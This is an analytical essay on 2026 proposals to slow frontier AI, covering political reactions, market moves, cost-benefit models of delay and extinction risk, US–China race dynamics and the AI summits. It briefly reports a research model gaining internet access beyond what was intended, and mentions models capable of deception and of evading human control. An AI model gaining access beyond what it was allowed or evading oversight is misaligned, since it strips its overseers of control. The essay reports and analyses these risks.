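2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
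3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman, Elon Musk back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s warning*. Musk agreed with Amodei but later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports.

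President Trump rejected the idea. In posts on 14 September, he described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and said it pleased only China (Republic World, *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'*). In a later post, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and described AI as the greatest engine of economic development in history (The New Republic, *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*).

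China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". NDTV presents this as a rejection of Amodei's plan, but Republic World suggests the spokesman was answering a question about the dangers of a Chinese lead in AI. The state-backed Global Times was more direct, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding back Chinese technology.

OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

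During that pause, on 29 September, Trump hosted technology executives at the White House. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

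Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It includes no common testing method or government-appointed auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Its four promises also don't limit how fast a company may improve its models, and such a limit was the main point of Amodei's essay. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

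In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

### Why some technology shares rose

On 14 September, the first trading day after the essay, an index of American-listed chipmakers fell 5.9%. Nvidia lost 3.4%, as The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026) reports. The Japanese investor SoftBank fell by as much as 13.2%, and the Dutch machine maker ASML by 5.9%, according to Business Standard's *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026).

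Investors had other worries that day. The interest rate on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5% for the first time since 2023, oil cost more than $105 a barrel, and traders saw a 90% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates two days later. Altman had also just said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026.

The pattern of gains and losses suggests that the calls for a slowdown did matter. Higher interest rates tend to hurt most technology companies, but in morning trading Alphabet rose by almost 2%, Microsoft by 1.6% and Meta by 1.4%. In *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026), Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson says that if progress slows, these companies can stop adding data centres and collect the returns on those they have. Nvidia, by contrast, needs them to keep buying. The software companies ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday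 gained between 4% and 7.4%. This also fits, because investors had feared that AI companies would take their business.

The essay accounts for much less of the longer decline. Chip shares had lost 19% since June, and that one-day fall made up less than a third of the loss. Even after it, the chip index was up 57% for the year.

The S&P 500, which covers 500 large American companies, fell only 0.48%. Share prices depend on how likely investors think a slowdown is, as well as how much it would cost, so the small fall doesn't show that the cost would be low. If investors saw a 10% chance of a slowdown that would halve the value of chipmakers, chip shares should fall by 5%. Deutsche Bank found it hard to imagine companies stepping back while their rivals pressed ahead, and Luria pointed out that nobody had announced a moratorium. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were still on course for more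 than $1 trillion of combined capital expenditure in 2027.

### What a year of delay costs

Delaying new models costs much less than delaying the use of existing ones. An insurer that needs three years to reorganise around today's models loses little if the next one arrives a year late. Semafor argues that current models could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped, as long as companies kept building data centres. This seems right for most office work, though the rapid growth in requests to OpenAI's newest models suggests that some customers would soon feel the lack of the next generation.

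Under Musk's version, by contrast, customers would lose the benefits of new models that companies keep to themselves, while the companies could still use AI to speed up the research that worries Amodei. A company might still hold back a dangerous model until it has better safeguards, but that is a different measure from slowing research.

Suppose a delay leaves American output 1% lower for one year. In an economy of $31 trillion, that costs

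$$0.01 \times \$31\text{ trillion} = \$310\text{ billion}$$

At that rate, OpenAI's 11-day pause would have cost about $9 billion even if it had held back the whole industry.

The cost could be larger if all the gains from AI arrive a year late. Output would be slightly lower each year until the economy catches up. Ignoring interest and other growth, these losses add up to the final percentage gain multiplied by one year's GDP. The total is about $360 billion with Acemoglu's GDP gain of 1.16%, $2.1 trillion with Aghion and Bunel's 6.8%, and $4.7 trillion with Goldman Sachs's 15%. If AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year indefinitely, a one-year delay would leave output about 7% lower in every later year. These are upper estimates for Amodei's proposal, since companies could keep rolling out the models they already have.

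A delay that costs $310 billion is justified only if it prevents at least that much expected damage. When American agencies assess safety rules, they value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million. The table uses $10 million per death and a population of 340 million.

| Catastrophe | Assumed loss | Cut in its probability that would justify $310 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack with no deaths | $500 billion | 62 percentage points |
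| Disaster that kills 1% of Americans | $34 trillion | 0.9 percentage points |
| Death of all Americans | $3,400 trillion | 0.009 percentage points, or about 1 in 11,000 |

The financial damage from the internet takeover that Amodei describes would therefore probably not justify the delay on its own, but the risk of mass deaths easily could. Even with the large gains that Goldman Sachs estimates, cutting the risk of losing everyone by 0.14 percentage points would justify the delay. The last row is only a rough guide, because the $10 million figure comes from choices about small risks, such as taking dangerous jobs. The row also leaves out deaths in other countries and people not yet born.

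Spending during the pandemic offers a more cautious comparison. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones, the economist behind the weak-link argument, estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a death risk of about 0.3%. At the same ratio, 1% of GDP would be a fair price for removing a risk of about 0.08%.

All of these thresholds are low, so the main uncertainty is whether a delay makes AI any safer. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now study models capable of deception and cyberattacks. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could have learned too little about these dangers from the models they had then. His argument is plausible, but he doesn't measure how much risk a year would remove. If companies keep adding chips during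 the delay, their models may also improve suddenly afterwards, which would cancel some of the time gained.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, a society can run advanced AI for $T$ years and then switch it off for good. While AI runs, consumption grows at a rate $g$, and each year there is a probability $\delta$ that AI kills everyone. The society chooses $T$ to make this as large as possible:

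$$e^{-\delta T}\,u\!\left(c_0 e^{gT}\right)$$

The first term is the chance of surviving, and the second is the wellbeing, or utility, that people get from their consumption at the end. The best time to stop is when

$$\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c} = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, which Jones sets at 6 for Americans today. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk, the right side is 10. Another year of AI then brings a gain worth 10% of a year's consumption and an expected loss worth 6% (1% of 6), so it is worth continuing. As people get richer, they have more to lose and extra consumption matters less to them, so the left side rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

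How soon that happens depends on $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At $\gamma = 1$, doubling someone's consumption adds the same utility whether they are rich or poor. When $\gamma$ is higher, rich people gain less from a doubling than poor people do.

| $\gamma$ | Years of AI | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
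| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

With $\gamma = 1$, the best choice carries a one in three chance that everyone dies. With $\gamma = 2$, the society stops after less than five years. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side falls to 5, already below 6, so the society should never switch AI on, whatever $\gamma$ is.

The results differ so much because utility has a ceiling when $\gamma$ is above one. At $\gamma = 2$, Jones's calibration puts today's utility at 6, and infinite wealth would raise it only to 7, so people should accept at most a one in seven chance of extinction in exchange for it. At $\gamma = 1$ there is no ceiling, so enough consumption can make up for almost any risk.

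Jones's simple model doesn't include the option of waiting to make AI safer, but we can use it to estimate what safety is worth. At $\gamma = 2$, the best use of AI with a 1% annual risk raises expected utility by 1.4%. If safety research first cut the annual risk to 0.5%, society could run AI for 11 years and triple its consumption, and the gain in expected utility would be 5.2%, nearly four times as large. A short delay that halved the risk would therefore be well worth it, but delay would only postpone the gain if researchers learned nothing in the meantime.

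*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) compares a wider set of outcomes, including one in which AI takes control and causes extinction much later. In the best case, AI does all the work and output grows as fast as the stock of computers and robots, perhaps 20% to 30% a year. In their model, a planner who cares only about human welfare and has a realistic aversion to risk would pay a great deal to avoid the bad cases, even if extinction were unlikely. The planner might choose not to develop such AI if the risk could not be removed entirely. These results change only if utility has no upper limit, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety.

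Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Their model supports this only if the spending works. Like Jones, they have to assume the size of the risk, and they also assume that energy will not hold back growth. If it does, AI's benefits are smaller and justify less risk.

### How longer lives change the answer

Extra consumption matters less and less to people who are already rich, but extra years of life may not lose value in the same way. Suppose AI halves the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years if the rate were the same at every age. If people also give 1% less weight to each later year, the value of a life is

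$$\frac{u}{0.01 + 0.01} = 50u \quad\text{without AI, and}\quad \frac{u}{0.01 + 0.005} \approx 67u \quad\text{with it}$$

People should then accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 25%, because three quarters of 67 years is about 50 years. The result doesn't depend on $\gamma$, since consumption stays the same and both the gain and the risk are measured in years of life. Jones likewise finds that people who would accept only a small risk for more consumption would accept a much larger one for longer lives.

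That calculation compares having AI with never having it, so it doesn't apply to a one-year delay. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually halve the death rate, then with a year's delay about 30 million people, or about 0.4% of the world's population, would lose the chance of a much longer life. The delay would still save lives on balance if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Someone who would accept a 25% risk to get AI at all should therefore be willing to wait a year for a modest improvement in safety.

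The medical benefits make the threshold much higher than the 0.009 points in the earlier table. The harm from a delay also depends on a person's age and health. A patient with an incurable cancer may die before a cure arrives, while a healthy ten-year-old has decades in which to benefit. Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But new drugs need trials that take years, and researchers could keep using existing models during a slowdown, so a one-year delay in new models would probably delay cures by less than a year.

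### Why each country wants to race

Each country may prefer to race even if everyone would be better off going slower. Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. He applies it to companies as well as to the United States and China.

Suppose a lead in AI adds 3 points to the leading country's score and takes 3 from the other's. Each country that races also creates enough danger to lower both scores by 2 points. The table gives the American score first and the Chinese score second, and all the values are invented.

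| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States slows | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |
| United States races | 1, −5 | −4, −4 |

If China slows, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. If China races, the United States gets −4 by racing and −5 by slowing. Racing is better for the United States in both cases, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get −4, although each would get 0 if both slowed.

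The dilemma disappears if the danger is large enough. If each country that races lowers both scores by 4 points instead of 2, a country that races alone gets −1, so it does better to slow down whatever its rival does. Trump and Amodei may disagree about slowing down partly because they disagree about how large the danger is. A lead that becomes permanent, as in many of RAND's simulations, would be worth more than 3 points and would make racing more attractive.

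How much the United States would lose by slowing alone depends on whether its competitors can advance without American models to learn from. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the leading public ones, so a year without new American models could be long enough for a Chinese developer to take the lead. But Chinese companies learn partly from American models, so they might slow down too. The United States would also keep its much larger supply of chips.

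Verification gives a country less reason to cheat because it is more likely to be caught. Suppose two countries agree to slow down, and each will race if it catches the other racing. Cheating then gains a country 1 point if it goes undetected and loses it 4 points if it is detected, so cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 20%. If a lead is worth 10 points, cheating is worthwhile unless that chance is at least two thirds. Detection also has to come early enough for the other country to catch up.

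Inspectors could count the chips in large data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Checking what the chips do would be harder, since the same processors can serve customers or train a new model. Even the number of chips is uncertain, because nobody knows how many have been smuggled into China. Evaluators inside the companies could see much more, but China and the United States would each have to trust whoever sent them.

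The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a proposal for such an agreement in July 2026. *AI 2040: Plan A* would have the United States and China pause frontier research for a couple of years while growth continued with existing models. Semafor says the plan includes elaborate methods to stop countries from cheating but reads a bit like a fairy tale, because world leaders would have to set aside politics and self-interest. The two governments have since set up a hotline for AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but offers no way to verify that anyone has slowed down.

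Amodei wants talks with China and continued export controls. The controls may give the United States more time to develop AI slowly, but they also give China a reason to see any agreement as an attempt to keep it behind.

Kaushik Basu thinks the United States should show restraint even without an agreement. He notes that the only country to use nuclear weapons in war did so when it was the only one that had them, so a second AI power might be safer than a monopoly. That argument is stronger for deliberate attacks than for accidents, since a second country with dangerous AI adds a second place where an accident can happen.

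### A safety agreement or a cartel

Competition law usually forbids companies from agreeing to release better products more slowly. The Financial Times column *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, in The Irish Times, mentions the suspicion that AI leaders want a "cosy cartel" with regulators on their side, or simply relief from a very expensive race. Yeni Safak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power* reports that Vice President Vance said the companies' requests for regulation felt a bit like "a Trojan horse".

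Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing down. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. The investor Michael Burry dismissed the warnings as "cover for real uncontrollable slowing growth". The rapid growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue in 2026 doesn't support his claim.

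The companies have something to gain from a slowdown. Compute makes up more than half of Anthropic's costs, so training fewer models could make it more profitable. But a cartel also has to keep competitors out, which would be difficult here. The technology analyst Dan Ives expects Meta and other developers to use any slowdown by OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up. Customers could also switch to cheap Chinese models. An American agreement would be much more valuable to its members if the government also banned those models or made it too expensive for new companies to enter the market.

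The Financial Times column supports slowing down despite these suspicions, because governments also regulate banks, drugs and nuclear power. It describes a proposal by former US Treasury secretaries Hank Paulson and Robert Rubin for a presidential working group on AI. A similar group for financial markets lets competitors discuss shared dangers with the government without breaking competition law. Paulson and Rubin also want a treaty with China.

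The terms of an agreement would show whether it mainly serves safety or profits. A safety agreement has to limit risky training and allow outside inspection, but it doesn't have to fix prices, divide up customers or stop companies from selling existing models. If progress slowed and the price of using today's models also stopped falling, competition authorities would have good reason to investigate.

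## What governments have said about the economy at the AI summits

To slow AI down together or share its gains, governments would need somewhere to negotiate. They have held four large AI summits so far, at Bletchley Park in England, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and each produced a joint declaration. None of the declarations is a treaty, so governments face no legal penalty for ignoring their promises.

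| Declaration | Endorsed by | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes |

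### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The Bletchley meeting was mainly about the dangers of AI. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentional or not, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They wrote about the economy only in general terms, supporting inclusive growth, regulation that leaves room for innovation, and help for developing countries to build their own AI expertise. They listed employment among the areas where AI is already used, but did not mention job losses or competition between AI companies.

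The discussions covered more of the economy than the declaration did. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants discussed training people for new jobs and countries that can't develop AI themselves but will still be affected by it. The UK, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced an £80 million programme, about 0.25% of the cost of a one-gigawatt American data-centre campus, to support responsible AI in Africa.

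Governments kept several of the promises they made at the Bletchley summit. They backed a scientific report on AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit, and the work continues as the International AI Safety Report. The UK opened the first government institute for testing AI models. AI companies voluntarily agreed to independent testing of their next models, but several participants thought such commitments would eventually need to be legally binding.

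In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU gave economic aims as much prominence as safety. Their *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals. A day later, ministers from a larger group of countries gave more detail in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They intended to support AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance to raise productivity, make AI resources easier for small firms to get, and look for ways to retrain workers. They set no budget or deadline for these plans.

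The promises with deadlines were about safety. The ministers hoped to propose thresholds for severe model risks before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains none. Leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks by the same date, as FE News reported, and came closer to keeping their promise. By March 2025, METR had counted twelve companies that had published one, although some signatories still had not. California has since passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish such frameworks, so a voluntary promise can become a legal duty.

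### Paris

France broadened the summit's agenda and renamed it the AI Action Summit. The signatories to its declaration wanted to narrow digital divides, use AI to improve work, and prevent a few companies from dominating the market. No other summit declaration deals with market concentration. The signatories also proposed a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs and workplaces. President Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI, most of it private.

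Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed the international AI declaration, apparently for opposite reasons, as the Law Gazette noted. In a letter explaining the decision to a member of the House of Lords, the British minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the UK agreed with much of the text but found it too vague about global governance and too weak on national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told the BBC that it was hard to tell what the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

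The American government gave no official reason, but Vice President Vance had made his view of regulation clear in a speech at the summit, where he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). So the UK seems to have wanted a stronger text and the United States a weaker one.

One promise from the Paris summit was that the International Energy Agency would open an observatory on AI and energy on 10 April 2025, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025). The observatory opened on that date.

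### New Delhi

The New Delhi summit focused mainly on access. The signatories of its declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) want every country to be able to afford to develop and use AI. They expect open-source AI to help successful applications spread across industries, and they want more training for workers and officials. On safety, they mention security, technical solutions and voluntary measures led by industry. Companies pledged most of the money announced at the summit, mainly for data centres in India.

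The signatories mostly "take note" of new initiatives instead of agreeing to carry them out. These include a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses that other countries can copy, a network of scientific institutions and a set of principles for retraining workers. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a text of two or three pages.

That helps explain why so many governments could endorse the New Delhi text, including those of the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran. Britain's decision to sign is harder to reconcile with its reasons for refusing in Paris, since the text is no clearer about governance or national security than the Paris one.

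### Why the agenda changed

The word "risk" appears more than 15 times in the Bletchley declaration and never in the New Delhi declaration. Word counts are a crude measure, but the commitments also shifted away from risk. In 2024 ministers planned to define severe risks, including AI that evades human control, whereas in 2026 they noted a voluntary collection of safety tools.

Some observers think economic aims pushed safety aside. Krishnamurthy (2025) reported in *India, China, over 50 other countries sign declaration* that the Paris summit had sidelined discussion of AI's risks. Business groups welcomed this change. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called Vance's speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as a safety issue. The timing was poor, because models became much more capable of doing harm over this period. Two months after the New Delhi summit, Anthropic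 thought its new model was too good at hacking to release to the public.

A good argument for the wider agenda is that poorer countries have little reason to attend a meeting only about risk. A minister from Senegal or Nepal can't make a laboratory in San Francisco test its models more carefully, but they can ask for cheaper computing power or for models that work well in local languages. Three African countries endorsed the Bletchley declaration and twelve endorsed the one from New Delhi. The increase is partly because the UK had invited fewer countries.

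This argument explains why governments added access to the agenda, but not why they dropped the work on severe risks. Working on one takes little money or time from the other, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the Seoul statement, which covered both. Governments seem more likely to have dropped the work on severe risks because the government in Washington changed and because it is hard to write anything specific that 90 countries will accept.

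### Jobs and development in the scientific report

The International AI Safety Report 2026, published shortly before the New Delhi summit, is more specific about jobs than any of the declarations. It predicts that AI will automate many cognitive tasks, particularly in office work, and notes that economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for the lost ones. It finds no effect on total employment so far, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing.

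In the summit declarations, governments mainly propose retraining to address AI's effects on jobs, but this may not fit the problem. A 23-year-old who can't get a first job as a writer, for example, has no previous job to retrain from. The summits also produced nothing on wages, unemployment benefits or who should pay for the training.

The 2025 edition of the same report warned that AI research and development was concentrated in a few Western countries and China, and that this could make the rest of the world more dependent on them. The 2026 edition finds that use is also very uneven, with low rates across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Cheap models could narrow the gap in use fairly quickly, but they would narrow the gap in development much less, because a country that downloads a model still needs researchers and a lot of compute to build a better one.

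### The Geneva summit in June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, alongside a yearly UN event on practical uses of AI. According to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026), Switzerland has two priorities, which are to make AI a source of prosperity and progress for everyone and to promote its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Switzerland also wants to establish stable procedures for international talks on AI, which would be useful because each host so far has largely set its own agenda.

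The scope of the second priority is unclear. NDTV describes it as the use of AI, while Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* describes it as responsible development. A summit about use could discuss how hospitals check an AI diagnosis without discussing how companies train their models. The September 2026 proposals to slow AI down are almost entirely about training.

Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the European particle-physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is in charge of turning the two priorities into a programme. At CERN, countries share equipment that few of them could afford alone, which is close to what many governments want for AI. But the summit's budget is about 6 million Swiss francs, which is enough to run a conference but not to buy computers. When Switzerland first announced the summit in February 2026, it also wanted to draw attention to international law and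 fundamental rights, according to the Swiss government's *President Parmelin meets Indian Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi* (2026).

### The American–Chinese talks of September and November 2026

The United States and China, which build nearly all the leading models, have also started to discuss AI directly. When President Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed in writing to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to create a channel for AI incidents. Their texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

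Trump was much less cooperative when he spoke to reporters. He said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was at least a year ahead of China and intended to stay there (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). A year's lead is much longer than the gap of about three months between the best public models and the best open-weight ones, though he may have been counting models that American companies haven't released.

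The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and this time most of what is known comes from interviews and press conferences.

| What they are said to have agreed | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (September) | Both governments' written statements |
| A channel for AI incidents (September) | Both governments' written statements |
| More cooperation on AI (November) | China's written account |
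| "Joint guardrails" on AI (November) | Trump's remarks to reporters |
| Human involvement in major military decisions (November) | A television interview with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |

The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) reports that, according to China's account, Xi also called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. The White House had not published its own account when CNA published *Warm embrace, fragile truce* a day or so after the meeting. Trump announced the guardrails on 20 November but gave no details of what they would cover or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

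The military agreement could be the most important of these, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent described it as a ban on launching any "major military operation" without a human involved. Because there is no text, nobody can say what counts as major, or whether a person who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds counts as involved.

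Even the written agreements take time to put into practice. The incident channel was still not working in mid-November, and the two sides relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Bessent said the two countries would use the Shenzhen talks to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share methods for testing advanced systems. Shared tests would be real progress, because neither country could check an agreement on dangerous models without a common way to measure the danger.

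The talks did not address the main economic dispute, which is over AI chips. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and CNA found no mention of AI chips in China's account of it. The United States and China are also building their own economic groups. In the same week, the United States and nine partners in Pax Silica signed a declaration promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology and against economic coercion. In July, China had agreed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, according to Asia Times (2026). For a country that wants cheap models or chips, joining one of these groups may be worth more than signing a summit declaration, but it could also make the country more dependent on one supplier.

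### What a summit can change

Summits are good at producing shared measurements, because these require little of governments and benefit everyone. The scientific report is the best example, and summits could do the same for economic statistics. The measured share of EU firms that use AI is about five times as large when the survey question covers any purpose rather than only production. Countries that ask different questions can't compare their answers, and a summit could get them to agree on the same one.

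Common standards can save companies money as well as make AI safer. If 30 countries accept the same safety test, a developer can run it once instead of 30 times, which matters most to small companies. In Seoul, ministers planned for their safety institutes to share evaluation data and write testing guidelines together. Standards can have an effect without being law, because a government can require them when it buys AI for hospitals or tax offices.

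Research is also cheaper when countries do it together. A good test of a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon costs about the same to develop whether one country uses it or 50 do. The leaders of ten countries and the EU backed this kind of cooperation in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Some results would have to stay secret, though, because a detailed test could help an attacker.

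Access programmes are harder because someone has to pay for the computing time, and a charter can only set out which researchers should get it. The £80 million from Bletchley is small, but it had named funders, which makes it a more serious commitment than most of the initiatives in the New Delhi declaration.

Most of the decisions that determine who gains from AI are made outside these summits. National parliaments set taxes, and governments negotiate international tax rules mainly through the OECD and the UN. A summit declaration cannot recover the income tax a government loses when foreign AI services replace workers. National governments or the EU set export controls, tariffs and subsidies, and the World Trade Organization handles some of the disputes.

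The presidents and prime ministers who attend summits have power over many of these things at home and could agree to use it. But a declaration needs the consent of everyone who signs, and a government with a strong position in chips or models has little reason to give up that advantage in a negotiation with 89 others. A smaller group can go further, as the Pax Silica members are trying to do on smuggling.

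The summits have even less influence over financial supervision. Central banks and regulators monitor the debt that finances data centres and coordinate through their own bodies, such as the Financial Stability Board. If an insurer has lent too much to data centres, its supervisor can order it to hold more capital, a power that the technology ministers who negotiate most of the text at an AI summit usually lack.
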